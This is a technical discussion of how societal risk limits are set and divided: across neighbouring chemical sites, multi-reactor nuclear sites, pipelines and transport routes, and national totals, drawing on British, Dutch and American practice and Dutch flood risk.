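The boundary between two chemical sites usually determines which operator an accident is attributed to, even though an explosion can cross it. The Purple Book treats neighbouring sites as separate even when they are similar. The operator must calculate selection numbers at eight or more points around the entire boundary, no more than 50 metres apart, including where it adjoins a similar establishment. Where the site borders water, the operator uses points on the opposite bank instead.

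A neighbouring site still matters when the analyst decides which substances to include. Uijt de Haag and Ale let an authority exclude a substance on grounds of quantity and distance only if it can neither cause a major accident itself nor set one off among other dangerous substances, at the same establishment or elsewhere. A small tank near the fence may therefore have to stay in the assessment because it could set off an accident at the neighbouring site.

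British practice is similar. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, told inspectors how to judge whether a major-hazard site had reduced its risks as far as reasonably practicable. It described an approach some operators take, which begins with mapping the hazardous installations nearby, including those that an accident on the site could damage and those that could cause an accident there. HSE calls either case a domino effect.

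Mapping these links leaves open whose total should include a joint accident. Suppose company A's plant has 20 explosions per million years, each killing ten people. Five of the 20 also burst a tank next door at company B, which kills another 50 people each time. If each company records only the deaths from its own plant, A reports 20 accidents with ten deaths each and B reports five with 50 each. The table compares their combined reports with the accidents the neighbours actually face.

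| Deaths (N or more) | Sum of the two reports, per million years | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 20 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 60 | 0 | 5 |

The sum includes too many accidents and omits the worst one. Expected deaths are 450 per million years in both columns, so checking the potential loss of life would not reveal the error.

If both companies report the joint accident in full, it is no longer missing, but the area's total counts it twice. The best rule is probably for each company to include the full toll of every joint accident in its own assessment, so that A has a reason to prevent the explosion and B has a reason to move the tank. The regulator would then count each joint accident once when it adds up the area's total. The two companies would have to share information, which competitors may not want to do.

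### Reactors that share a site

Nuclear analysts have studied this problem in the most detail. The usual measure of reactor safety is core damage frequency, the yearly frequency of accidents that severely damage the fuel in one reactor. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations* (2021), traditional risk assessments consider each reactor separately even when several share a site.

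For a site with several reactors, a limit per site-year is much stricter than the same limit per reactor-year. If a regulator allows one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, a site with six reactors, all at the limit and failing independently, would have one about every 1,700 years. If the regulator instead allowed one per 10,000 site-years, each of the six reactors would have to have no more than one accident per 60,000 years. The difference is larger for small modular reactors, which a company may install in larger groups.

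Even "one reactor" has an unclear boundary. Used fuel stays hot and radioactive for years, and operators keep it in pools of water beside the reactor. Core damage frequency does not cover the pool. The IAEA notes that analysts in Russia use a measure that includes the pool and the other places where the reactor's fuel is kept. The same reactor could therefore have a higher figure in Russia without being any less safe.

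The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011 showed what assessing each reactor separately can miss. An earthquake and tsunami cut off power to most of the site, and three of its six reactors melted down. Hydrogen from one of them flowed through shared exhaust pipes into the building of a fourth, which had no fuel in its reactor, and exploded there. Separate assessments of the three reactors could each have included a tsunami and still missed the possibility of three releases in one accident, with one workforce dealing with all of them at once. The accident showed that such events can happen, though a single case is little evidence of how often. According to the IAEA, it renewed interest in how to combine the risks from different hazards and different sources of radiation.

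Analysts now have a separate measure for each way of counting. The estimates for Seabrook, an American station planned with two reactors, show how these measures are related.

| Measure | Accidents it counts | Seabrook, per million years |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage frequency | Those that damage one particular reactor, whatever happens to the other | 230 |
| Single-unit core damage frequency | Those that damage exactly one reactor on the site | 400 |
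| Multi-unit core damage frequency | Those that damage both | 32 |
| Site core damage frequency | Those that damage at least one | 430 |

Adding the two reactors' own figures gives 460, which is about 30 too many because it counts each double accident twice.

Including fuel pools greatly increases the number of possible combinations. Eight reactors alone have 255, while six reactors with a pool each have 4,095 combinations of reactors and pools. The IAEA notes that analysts have reason to use cautious approximations for large sites instead of investigating every possible link.

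To estimate the frequency of each combination, analysts link the models that they already have for single reactors. These use two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an event such as the loss of the electricity grid and branches each time a safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. In one method that the IAEA describes, the analyst:

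1. takes every sequence in a reactor's event tree that ends in core damage and converts it into a fault tree;
2. does the same for the other reactors and the fuel pools;
3. builds one event tree for the whole site, with these fault trees at its branches;
4. marks the faults that reactors have in common, so that one failure counts at all of them.

Analysts tried a similar approach in a pilot study of the Paks power station in Hungary. The calculations can take a long time, and a combined model may be too large for the software, so analysts sometimes have to simplify the fault trees.

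The fourth step has the largest effect on the result. Suppose a storm cuts off the grid once in ten years, and each of two reactors then has a one in 1,000 chance of losing its backup power. If the backups fail independently, both reactors lose all power once in 10 million years. If instead one in 20 backup failures has a cause that disables both, such as bad fuel from the same delivery, this happens about once in 200,000 years, or 50 times as often.

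Combining reactors with fuel pools is also difficult because analysts define damage differently for each. For a reactor it often means that the metal around the fuel has passed 1,200°C, and for a pool it usually means that the water no longer covers the fuel. The IAEA warns that adding the frequencies of these two kinds of damage may be meaningless, and that it makes more sense to combine radioactive releases or their consequences. That suits a societal limit, which is based on deaths, but it takes more work because the analyst has to trace every accident from the damaged fuel, through the spread of the release by the weather, to the effects on people outside.

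The models may also differ in quality. If the analysts estimated the reactor's risk carefully but made a pessimistic guess for the pool, the pool can dominate the total just because they know less about it. A decision-maker who sees only the total might then spend money on reducing the wrong risk.

### The site as the unit

The best argument for using the site as the unit is that one company can usually be held responsible for it. A limit for the whole site also lets that company look for the cheapest risk reduction anywhere on the site, whereas a limit for each tank would force it to improve every tank that exceeded the limit.

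In Britain this advantage is partly theoretical, because HSE does not force companies to reduce purely societal risks. In its guidance, HSE asks them to adopt cheap measures voluntarily in the short term, and suggests that larger improvements may come when old plant reaches the end of its life.

The other argument is that a site has identifiable neighbours. For explosives in transit, Williamson reports that deaths could extend to about 107 metres, even if fully loaded rail wagons set each other off. An analyst can count the people within that distance. An offshore platform is an even clearer case, because the people at risk are mostly its own crew. For nuclear sites, HSE calculates individual risk using invented neighbours, such as a child who is always in the nearest house. But the total number of deaths from a large release depends on people much further away, so the neighbours are a poor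 guide to it.

One objection to a limit per site is that people may live within reach of three or four sites, as they did at Canvey, and no single site's total then covers all of their risk. An owner can also split a site to meet the limit, and under one reading of HSE's footnote, selling half of the plant is enough.

For reactors, a site limit also affects where companies build. A company that wants six reactors can put them all on one site and share a single allowance, or put three on each of two sites and get two allowances. The second plan doubles the permitted number of accidents and brings the risk to a second community, but it makes one tsunami much less likely to reach all six reactors. A limit for each reactor, by contrast, does not discourage a company from crowding reactors together. Neither limit is clearly better, although a steep criterion line (a = 2) gives more weight to the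 danger of losing all six at once.

The objection about overlapping sites is the most serious, because it concerns the people the limit is supposed to protect. A regulator can meet it and still keep the site as the unit of responsibility. HSE already accepts that it generally assesses risks within much broader boundaries than it expects companies to use. The regulator could set a limit for each area, add up the risks from every site that can kill the same people, and give each company a share of the limit that it must stay within. For a lone chemical works in the countryside, the area and the site would be the same, so there would be little extra work. At a place like Canvey, once the existing companies had used up the area's limit, the regulator would have to refuse a new refinery or make those companies reduce their risks to make room for it.

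## Pipelines, railways and roads: limits per kilometre or for the whole route

An area-wide limit suits a place like Canvey, where the dangerous plants share the same neighbours. It is harder to apply to a long pipeline, which can pass dozens of communities. The pipeline's total risk grows with its length, but each neighbour is exposed to only a short stretch of it.

Delamotte, Lenoble and colleagues (2018), in *Methodology for risk evaluation of transportation of dangerous goods along a route*, give a formula for the length of that stretch. If an accident can kill people up to D metres away, and a house stands y metres from the route, only accidents within a length L can reach the house:

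L = 2√(D² − y²)

If a pipeline failure can harm people up to 250 metres away, a house 150 metres from the pipeline is exposed to failures along 400 metres of it, however long the pipeline is. According to UKOPA's *Societal Risk F-N Curves* (2006), a note from the association of British onshore pipeline operators, a gas pipeline typically fails 0.2 times per metre per million years. The house is therefore within reach of 80 failures per million years, or one in 12,500 years. At the same rate, a 200-kilometre pipeline fails somewhere once in 25 years, although not every failure kills someone. The natural unit is therefore 400 metres for the household and the whole pipeline for the company or the country.

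### The British kilometre

Britain's gas industry based its limit on the risk from its existing pipelines. *Societal Risk Criteria And Pipelines* (Schork, Lutostansky and Auvil, 2012) describes how the Institution of Gas Engineers and Managers (IGEM) plotted the network's F-N results per mile and drew a curve above all of them. IGEM treated anything below the curve as broadly acceptable, on the grounds that society already tolerated the network.

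In 2006 UKOPA wanted a similar limit for pipelines that carry other flammable substances, such as ethylene and propane. The vapour from these substances is often heavier than air, so a cloud can drift before it catches fire and may kill more people. UKOPA found that the central part of the gas curve, scaled from a mile to a kilometre, coincided with HSE's lower line (C = 1/10,000, a = 1). It proposed to apply HSE's criteria to each kilometre of pipeline, and the British standard for these pipelines, PD 8010-3, does so.

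Schork and colleagues, who work for the industrial gas company Air Products, report that the standard uses one kilometre because that length was judged to expose the public to about as much risk as a typical medium-sized chemical site under Britain's major-hazard regulations. A 200-kilometre pipeline therefore gets 200 allowances, which is consistent from the neighbours' point of view, since 200 chemical sites in a row would get the same number. But HSE counted a whole cross-country pipeline as one activity, so the standard gives this pipeline 200 times the allowance that HSE described.

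The match between the two curves is also weak evidence for a kilometre in particular. The vertical axis of UKOPA's graph covers eight powers of ten, so the difference between a kilometre and a mile would hardly show.

UKOPA's *Assessing Risks Overview of Pipeline QRA TD2* (2025) mentions 30 years of operation without a death in connection with the gas curve. That record doesn't show that the curve is in the right place. If a network has 10,000 kilometres of pipeline, all on the curve, and each kilometre has 10 accidents with ten or more deaths per million years, the expected number of such accidents in 30 years is three. A record of no deaths suggests that most of a network that size was well below the curve. New pipelines with risks as high as the curve allows could then be considerably more dangerous than those the public were used to.

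To judge a particular place, an analyst works out the interaction length, which is the stretch of pipeline where an accident could harm the people there. In UKOPA's draft standard, *PD 8010-3:2007* (2007), the analyst then adds up all accidents along this stretch and divides the total by the interaction length in kilometres.

Mullins, Doyle and Taylor (2018), in *The role of Individual and Societal Risk in the ALARP demonstration*, apply the method to a 1961 liquefied petroleum gas pipeline that passes a school and a pre-school centre. The sensitive stretch is 200 metres long and an accident could reach about 150 metres beyond either end, so the interaction length is about 500 metres. They therefore halve the limit lines. The risk falls in the middle band, and they conclude that spending £200,000 on concrete slabs and marker tape over the pipeline is justified, but spending another £150,000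 on remotely operated valves is not.

This scaling stops a short, crowded stretch from using up a whole kilometre's allowance. On a long stretch, however, it averages the crowded parts with the empty ones. UKOPA acknowledges in the 2007 draft that a pipeline may still pass without any upgrade where people are clustered along its route.

The draft's rule for parallel pipelines can be worse, because adding a second pipeline can increase the risk to neighbours while bringing the calculated figure below the limit. Suppose the limit for accidents that kill ten or more people is 10 per kilometre per million years. One pipeline has 15 such accidents per million years over a one-kilometre interaction length, and a second pipeline beside it has three over the same length. The draft tells the analyst to add the accidents and divide by the sum of the interaction lengths, which gives 18 divided by 2,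 or 9 per kilometre, and the pipelines pass. An analyst can avoid this by also checking the first pipeline by itself, or by dividing by the length of the shared corridor.

A limit per kilometre helps operators find the places that need attention, which a single total for the network would not do. UKOPA's *Societal Risk for Ethylene Pipelines* (2019) describes how operators surveyed the population along their network in 2012–13, after houses had spread towards several sections. They compared the population density with the highest density that the PD 8010-3 line would allow, then studied some of the more crowded sections individually.

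BSI, the British standards body, lists the 2009 edition of PD 8010-3, amended in 2013, as current, and IGEM still recommends an F-N line for gas pipelines. As Mullins and colleagues note, the IGEM criterion covers 1.6 kilometres and the PD 8010-3 criterion covers one, so anyone comparing them has to convert the length first.

### The worst kilometre in the Netherlands

The Dutch authorities also use a kilometre, but they look for the worst one. The limit for pipelines in RIVM's *Reference Manual Bevb Risk Assessment* (2023), from the national institute for public health and the environment, is

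F = 0.01/N²

for one kilometre. This allows an accident with ten or more deaths once in 10,000 years, and one with 100 or more once in a million years. RIVM's *Reference Manual Bevt Risk Assessment* (2023) has the same value for roads, railways and inland waterways. It is ten times the Dutch line for a fixed plant, so a single kilometre of road may have ten times as many accidents as an entire chemical works.

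For a gas pipeline, the software moves along the route and calculates the risk for the kilometre centred on each point. It then shows how far that risk is above or below the limit. Fixed kilometre sections can miss a breach by splitting a village's risk between them. Suppose the limit is 10 accidents per million years and a village accounts for 16. If a boundary between sections falls in the middle of the village, each section may have only eight, so both pass. A moving window that covers the whole village includes all 16 and exceeds the limit.

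The window stays one kilometre long even when houses occupy only part of it. If houses stand along 500 metres of pipeline and the next 500 metres are empty, the risk along the populated half can reach the limit for the whole kilometre, whereas the British scaling would halve that limit. RIVM also keeps the limit unchanged for a pipeline shorter than a kilometre, so two separate 500-metre pipelines laid end to end would together be allowed twice the risk of one continuous kilometre.

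The Dutch call the value an orientation value because an authority may exceed it with reasons. When a local authority plans buildings within 200 metres of a road, railway or waterway, it must report the societal risk and consider ways to reduce it, including other locations. It may skip the search for reductions if the risk is below 10% of the value, or if the plan raises the risk by less than 10% and the total stays below the value. Five successive plans that each add 9% would raise the risk by 54% without ever requiring that search. (RIVM has since updated its calculation methods, partly in preparation for a new planning law.)

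### The whole route in the United States

American analysts came to the opposite conclusion. In the Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a team at Sandia National Laboratories reviewed limits for carrying natural gas by rail, either liquefied or compressed. It recommended two lines for the entire route, from where workers load the gas to where they unload it:

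- above F = 0.001/N a year, the risk is unacceptable;
- below F = 0.00001/N a year, it is acceptable.

If the risk falls between the two lines, the applicant has to show that it is as low as reasonably practicable, and the regulator may still refuse. The team took both lines from an American standard for fixed plants that handle liquefied natural gas. A railway route across several states is therefore allowed as much risk as one plant.

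The main reason is that dividing by length can make a long route look safer than a short one with the same total risk. Suppose two routes each have 100 accidents per million years that kill ten or more people. If one is 100 kilometres long and the other is 1,000, their figures per kilometre are 1 and 0.1, although both should expect the same number of disasters. The team adds that an allowance that grows with every mile could encourage longer journeys. Judging only the worst kilometre, as the Dutch do, may miss much of the route's total risk. (The team quotes the Dutch limit for transport as 0.001/N² per kilometre, but RIVM's manuals have 0.01/N².)

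This approach is very strict on long routes. If a 2,000-kilometre route just meets the upper American line, each kilometre averages 0.05 accidents per million years that kill ten or more people. That is 1/200 of the level that British pipeline operators may treat as broadly acceptable. The team intended the limit to be harder to meet on longer routes, since they expose society to more accidents.

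A risk total for the whole route doesn't show where the risk is. A five-kilometre line through a town could use the entire allowance, and a long route could concentrate most of its risk on one village. The Federal Railroad Administration's analysts rely on a separate limit for individual risk to prevent this, which protects each villager but doesn't limit how many people an accident could kill.

A company might also get a second allowance by unloading the gas at a depot halfway and loading it onto another train, because the wording could allow it to treat the journey as two routes. To prevent this, a regulator would need to define a route by the gas's final destination.

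### A 200-kilometre pipeline under each rule

Suppose every kilometre of a 200-kilometre pipeline is exactly on the British lower line, with 10 accidents per million years that each kill ten or more people. Ruptures in different places are separate accidents, so the whole pipeline has 2,000 per million years, or one every 500 years on average. The table applies each rule to this pipeline, including the American railway limit for comparison.

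| Rule | Accidents with ten or more deaths, per million years | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British lower line, per kilometre | 10 | 10 | Just meets it |
| Dutch value, worst kilometre | 10 | 100 | One tenth of the limit |
| British lower line, whole pipeline | 2,000 | 10 | 200 times over |
| HSE's upper line, whole pipeline | 2,000 | 1,000 | Twice over |
| American upper line, whole route | 2,000 | 100 | 20 times over |

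A pipeline can be broadly acceptable when an analyst judges each kilometre separately, but intolerable when the analyst follows HSE's definition and treats the whole route as one activity. If every kilometre is on HSE's lower line, any pipeline longer than 100 kilometres exceeds the upper line, which is 100 times higher. This is a worst case, because real pipelines mostly run through countryside and are probably far below the lower line for most of their length.

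The Dutch result also depends on the death toll, because the Dutch line is steeper than the British one. The two lines meet at 100 deaths, but at 1,000 deaths the same kilometre would be at ten times the Dutch value.

### How long a segment should be

In the example above, the average and the worst kilometre are the same. Schork and colleagues give an invented six-kilometre stretch where they differ, with some kilometres above the line and the average below it. In a similar case, suppose that accidents with ten or more deaths happen 2, 3, 25, 20, 4 and 3 times per million years in six successive kilometres, and the limit is 10 per kilometre. All 25 accidents in the third kilometre happen in one half of it, beside a school, and nobody lives along the pipeline outside the six kilometres.

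| Segment length | Highest average, per kilometre | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 50 | Five times over |
| 1 km | 25 | 2.5 times over |
| 3 km | 16 | 1.6 times over |
| 6 km | 9.5 | Passes |
| 20 km | 2.9 | Passes |

Twenty kilometres falls within the range of 16 to 32 kilometres that an American guideline, cited by Schork and colleagues, suggests for judging the risk to a community. Swiss authorities, by contrast, apply a limit to 100-metre sections of road tunnel. The upper Swiss line is 0.001/N², so ten adjoining sections add up to 0.01/N², which is the Dutch limit for a kilometre. But the Swiss limit doesn't allow a dangerous 100 metres to be averaged with 900 safe ones.

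The distance over which an accident can cause harm is probably the best guide to segment length. A segment much longer than the stretch that can harm one group of people averages their risk with that of people elsewhere on the route. For the school in Mullins and colleagues' case, that stretch was half a kilometre, but for a toxic cloud from a railway wagon it might be several kilometres. The steps in the calculation should be shorter than the segment. Delamotte and colleagues warn that if the steps are too long, the analyst may miss a building between two calculation points.

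### What a limit per kilometre misses

Whatever the segment length, a limit per kilometre does not restrict the number of kilometres, so it can favour a longer route with more accidents in total. Suppose a direct route is 100 kilometres long and has 12 accidents per kilometre per million years, while a detour is 300 kilometres long and has eight per kilometre. Under a limit of 10 per kilometre, the regulator would refuse the direct route and allow the detour, even though the detour would have 2,400 accidents per million years and the direct route 1,200.

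The detour is still defensible, because it imposes less risk on each community. The difference in the totals may also be within the error of the estimates. Delamotte and colleagues cite a French guide for road tunnels that treats a less than threefold difference in expected deaths as insignificant. If the accidents on both routes have similar death tolls, neither the twofold difference in the totals nor the smaller difference per kilometre would be large enough to decide between the routes.

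A company also can't use a figure per kilometre to see how a pipeline compares with its other investments. Schork and colleagues suggest choosing a length equivalent to a fixed plant, based on the area an accident affects, the size of a typical community, or the money invested. The money invested is a poor basis for a public limit because it would give an expensive pipeline a different allowance from a cheap one with the same neighbours.

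A regulator can avoid most of these problems by checking both the worst stretch and the total for the route. The analyst needs the risk of every segment to calculate the total anyway, so the second check takes little extra work. Every kilometre of the 200-kilometre pipeline would pass the first check, but the regulator would still have to decide whether the pipeline is worth an accident with ten or more deaths every 500 years.

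## How to set a national limit and divide it

A regulator who has to decide whether a country can bear another hundred chemical plants needs a national limit. In 1991 a British advisory committee built one by scaling up the risk that ministers had tolerated in one place, Canvey Island. Dutch engineers instead proposed a limit on deaths across the whole country and then divided it among installations.

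### Scaling up from Canvey Island

The British committee had estimated the risk of transporting dangerous substances across the whole country, but its only benchmark was local. Williamson describes how it got from one to the other:

1. Divide the tolerable risk at Canvey by the tonnes of cargo handled there, which gives a tolerable risk per tonne.
2. Multiply by the tonnes traded in the whole country.
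3. Draw the result on the F-N graph as another line, parallel to the Canvey line.

The committee called the new line the national scrutiny level. It also proposed a local scrutiny level for a place such as a port, calculated by using the port's own trade in the second step. The table shows both levels, with invented tonnages. The committee's version of the Canvey limit allows an accident with 500 or more deaths once in 5,000 years.

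| Place | Cargo, million tonnes a year | Scrutiny level for 500 or more deaths | Local limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvey | 5 | once in 5,000 years | once in 5,000 years |
| Small port | 1 | once in 25,000 years | once in 5,000 years |
| Large port | 15 | once in 1,700 years | once in 5,000 years |
| Whole country | 100 | once in 250 years | none |

The local level is useful for the small port. If an accident with 500 deaths is likely there once in 10,000 years, the port meets the local limit, but each tonne of its cargo is more dangerous than a tonne at Canvey was, which is a good reason to ask why. The level is not useful for the large port, because a much lower risk would already be intolerable to the neighbours. A port's trade may justify some risk, but the committee did not let it raise the maximum risk to neighbours.

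Williamson says that a national risk approaching the national level "will not necessarily be intolerable", but that the government should give it special scrutiny. There are good reasons not to treat this level as a ban. A country that reaches it has the same risk per tonne as Canvey, which ministers had judged just tolerable. The total covers many places, and perhaps none of them has an intolerable risk. A ban would also have to stop some of the country's fuel deliveries, and the total doesn't show which ones. Scrutiny could show whether the risk is concentrated somewhere, in which case the local limit applies. Williamson admits that the committee did not fully resolve how to compare a national estimate with a local limit.

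### What the British totals showed

Purdy (1992), in *The Measurement of Risk from Transporting Dangerous Goods by Road and Rail*, calls the committee's five-year study the first to measure a nation's transport risk in such depth. Accident records were little help for the most dangerous cargoes, because nobody in Britain had died from a leak of liquefied gas from a damaged tanker. For road tankers, the analysts took American accident data and removed accident types unlikely in Britain. For explosives, they divided one typical road route into 28 sections and considered 11 load sizes in each, as if all national traffic passed through every section in turn.

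HSE later repeated the main calculations with traffic data from the mid-1990s. The table adds up the national results, in accidents per million years, from *The Risks from the Transport of Dangerous Goods in Great Britain* (Riley, Gadd and Rowlands, 2000).

| Substance and mode | 10 or more deaths | 100 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| LPG by road | 5,571 | 1,660 |
| LPG by rail | 1,867 | 229 |
| Petrol by road | 5,486 | 0 |
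| Petrol by rail | 5,763 | 0 |
| Chlorine by road | 131 | 49 |
| Ammonia by road | 132 | 12 |
| Total | 18,950 | 1,950 |
| Canvey limit for one locality | 10,000 | 1,000 |

On these estimates, Britain should expect an accident with ten or more deaths every 53 years. The total risk is almost twice the Canvey limit at both death tolls, yet Riley and colleagues conclude that the risks are tolerable. Their conclusion is reasonable because no single community bears all of the risk. The figures are also probably too high, because Riley and colleagues assumed that all LPG on the roads travels in large tankers and made no allowance for recent improvements in tanker design and driver training.

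A national total also depends heavily on which people the analyst counts. For LPG transported by road, the frequency of accidents with ten or more deaths falls from 5,571 to 540 if the analyst excludes motorists and counts only people beside the road.

The same data show how a scrutiny level based on tonnes responds to changes in trade, if we apply it to one substance at a time. Petrol shipments by rail fell by 9% between 1985 and 1994, but the risk rose because journeys became longer and tankers larger. The level would have fallen while the risk increased, which would have revealed a real problem. Over the same period, the tonnage of LPG carried by rail more than doubled, and the national risk grew with it. The level would have risen too, so the extra traffic alone would never have triggered scrutiny. A scrutiny level can therefore reveal that each tonne has become more dangerous, but it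 does not restrict the number of tonnes.

### Dividing a Dutch national limit

The Dutch method starts with a fixed total. The Technical Advisory Committee on Water Defences proposed this limit for any one activity in the whole country:

E + kσ ≤ 100β

Here E is the expected number of deaths a year, and the standard deviation σ measures how widely the yearly number varies around E. The committee proposed k = 3, which adds three standard deviations to E. The policy factor β depends on how voluntary the activity is and who benefits from it. TU Delft lists values of 0.01 for living near an LPG filling station, 0.1 for flooding, 1 for driving a car and 100 for mountain climbing.

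The standard deviation makes large accidents count for more. Suppose one activity has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing one person, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100 people. Both have 0.01 expected deaths a year, but their standard deviations are 0.1 and 1. With k = 3 the first scores 0.31 and the second 3.01, so the second uses up almost ten times as much of the limit. (TU Delft uses the same example, with two slips: its formula for the variance has N where it should have N², and the standard deviation it prints for the first activity, 0.0099, is really the variance.)

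The committee derived the scale of the limit from accident statistics, on the theory that a society's accident record shows what risk it accepts. This is open to doubt, since people may have put up with a risk because they didn't know about it or couldn't do anything about it.

To get from this total to a limit for one installation, suppose a country has n identical installations, each with a yearly probability p of an accident that kills N people.

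1. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is about pN² for one installation when p is small.
2. If the installations are independent, their variances add up. The total is npN², so σ = N√(np).
3. For rare, large accidents the expected number of deaths is small compared with kσ, so we can leave it out. The limit becomes kN√(np) ≤ 100β.
4. Squaring both sides and solving for p gives p ≤ [100β/(k√n)]²/N².

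This is a criterion line with a = 2 and

C = [100β/(k√n)]²

The slope of 2 follows from limiting the standard deviation, so the regulator doesn't choose it separately. If the national limit applied only to expected deaths, the same steps would give a slope of 1.

TU Delft credits this formula to a 1998 paper by Vrijling and colleagues, and notes that with β = 0.03, k = 3 and 1,000 installations, it gives the Dutch line for industrial plants, 0.001/N². This is correct, since 100β is 3, k√n is about 95, and the square of 3/95 is about 0.001. The table shows C for other values, with k = 3.

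| Policy factor β | 500 installations | 1,000 installations | 2,000 installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00022 | 0.00011 | 0.00006 |
| 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.0056 |

Doubling the number of installations halves the limit for each one. The policy factor β has a larger effect because C depends on its square. With β = 0.01, the value for an LPG filling station, the limit line would be nine times stricter than the actual limit line.

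The match with the Dutch line is weak evidence that 0.001/N² came from a national limit, because the government originally drew up that line for LPG filling stations, and one could match almost any line by choosing β freely. The Dutch line also has no term for the number of plants. If that number doubled, each plant's limit would stay at 0.001/N² and the national standard deviation could rise by 41%.

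### Testing the formula

Leaving out expected deaths in the third step causes only a small error unless the accidents are very small. With β = 0.03, the national limit is 3. If 1,000 installations are all exactly on the line and each has one possible accident that kills ten people, the national total is 3.1. If each accident kills one person instead, the total is 4.

The assumption that each installation has only one size of accident is more serious. A real plant can have accidents of many sizes, and its F-N curve could touch the line at every death toll from one to 1,000. A thousand such plants would each meet 0.001/N², but the national value of E + kσ would be 12.6, about four times the limit. The formula therefore guarantees the national limit only if each plant comes close to its line at no more than one death toll. A regulator can check whether the plants together meet the national limit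 by calculating E + kσ from their actual curves.

Whether the plants fail independently matters even more, because common-cause events raise the standard deviation much faster than separate accidents do. If 1% of each plant's accident frequency comes from events that hit all 1,000 plants at once, the national standard deviation more than triples. If the plants always failed together, C would have to be 1,000 times smaller to meet the same national limit.

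The formula also assumes identical installations. For unequal ones, Jonkman proposes giving each a share of the national constant in proportion to its size. He measures size by flights for airports, the weight or volume of stored materials for chemical plants, and inhabitants for areas at risk of flooding. He argues that larger installations generally bring larger benefits, and that identical limits would cost them much more to meet. But he also notes that, for floods, cost-benefit analysis supports better protection for larger areas, because a dike that protects more people and property is worth more money.

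The regulator must also know how many installations there are. If it assumes 1,000 and there are 2,000, the national standard deviation can exceed its limit by 41% even though every installation complies. The error could be far larger if nobody has decided whether a filling station counts as an installation like a refinery.

### Adding up the floods from one storm

Floods in the Netherlands are a good test of a national limit because one storm can hit many places. Much of the country consists of dike rings, which are low-lying areas enclosed by dikes and high ground. In the 1953 flood, the sea broke through at about 140 points, in about ten of today's rings.

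*The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, a study of Dutch flood policy, contains a preliminary national F-N curve. The analysts estimated the expected deaths in each ring by multiplying four numbers: the population, the fraction living in the part that floods, the fraction who would not have left in time, and the fraction of those who would die. The last of these ranged from 0.5% along the rivers to 1% on the coast. They then assumed that the number of deaths follows an exponential distribution:

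F = P × e^(−N/m)

where P is the yearly probability of a flood in the ring and m is the expected number of deaths if it happens. The table lists the eight rings with the highest societal risk. C is the height of the lowest line with a = 2 that the ring would meet.

| Dike ring | Floods per million years | Expected deaths in a flood | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJsselmonde | 250 | 1,341 | 150 |
| South Holland | 100 | 1,566 | 103 |
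| Eiland van Dordrecht | 500 | 393 | 39 |
| West-Brabant | 357 | 452 | 39 |
| Voorne-Putten | 192 | 600 | 36 |
| Alblasserwaard and Vijfheerenlanden | 500 | 332 | 28 |
| Hoeksche Waard | 500 | 332 | 28 |
| Lopiker- en Krimpenerwaard | 500 | 328 | 27 |

(The published C looks too low for the first two rings. The exponential formula gives about 240 and 130. The published values match the curves at 5,000 deaths, so the analysts may have tested only a few death tolls.)

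To combine the rings, the analysts sorted them into five water systems, such as the coast and the rivers below the tidal limit. They assumed that all the rings in a system flood at once, so they added the death tolls at each frequency. They treated floods in different systems as separate events, so they added the frequencies at each death toll.

The choice matters because the limit line is steep. With a = 2, one flood that hits two similar rings uses up twice as much of the limit as two separate floods would, as with plants that fail together. In the national results, the tidal stretches of the rivers largely determine the frequency of floods with more than 500 deaths, because both storms at sea and high river flows threaten the rings there.

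The analysts call their assumption somewhat conservative, and the effect of dike breaches on river levels is one reason to agree. When a dike breaks upstream, water leaves the river and the level falls downstream, so a flood in one dike ring can protect another. De Bruijn, Diermanse and Beckers (2014), in *An advanced method for flood risk analysis in river deltas*, cite a study of the Rhine in Germany in which allowing for such breaches lowered the once-in-5,000-years flow near the Dutch border from 17,500 to about 15,500 cubic metres a second.

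De Bruijn and colleagues avoid assuming that rings always flood together or always separately. They simulate 2,000 storms and river floods in the Rhine and Meuse delta, where dikes could break at 171 places. For each event the computer:

1. draws the river flows, the sea level and the strength of every stretch of dike at random, and decides whether the storm surge barrier near Rotterdam closes;
2. works out how the water level changes, opens a breach wherever the water exceeds the dike's strength, and removes the escaping water from the river;
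3. looks up the deaths for each breach and subtracts the people who would have left in time, on average 75% along the rivers but only 15% in the tidal area;
4. adds up the deaths from all the breaches in that event.

The analyst then builds the F-N curve from whole events, so nobody has to guess how often two rings flood together. The result still depends on other assumptions, such as that the strengths of different stretches are unrelated. If builders made the same mistake along many dikes, the simulation would not account for it.

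### Comparing the flood total with the limit

The limit needs no division when it applies to the whole country, and the line's constant is (100β/k)². This is 11 when β = 0.1, which allows a flood with 1,000 or more deaths once in 90,000 years, and 1,111 when β = 1, which allows one every 900 years.

According to the exponential formula, the eight rings in the table together have about 360 floods per million years that kill 1,000 or more people, or one every 2,800 years, even if the rings always flood separately. This rate is 32 times the limit for β = 0.1 and about a third of the limit for β = 1.

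However, the same eight rings fail the original limit on deaths at β = 1. Their expected deaths are 1.5 a year and their standard deviation is 46, so the total is 141 against a limit of 100. On the F-N graph, they never use more than 37% of the allowance. The two tests give different results, though they should be equivalent, because each ring can have floods of many sizes and the F-N line checks only one death toll at a time. A regulator that adopts the national limit on deaths should therefore test against it directly and use the F-N line only as a rough guide.

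How the regulator divides the national limit matters as much as how high the limit is. With β = 0.1 and about 100 rings, equal division gives each ring C = 0.11. South Holland has 3.6 million of the roughly 10 million people in flood-prone areas, so Jonkman's rule gives it 36% of the national constant, or C = 4. He estimates that C would have to be about 100 to allow the area's actual risk. That is 25 times South Holland's limit if shares are based on population, and about 900 times if they are equal. It is also nine times the limit for the entire country, so no division would bring South Holland within its limit. The government would have to strengthen the dikes or accept a higher β.

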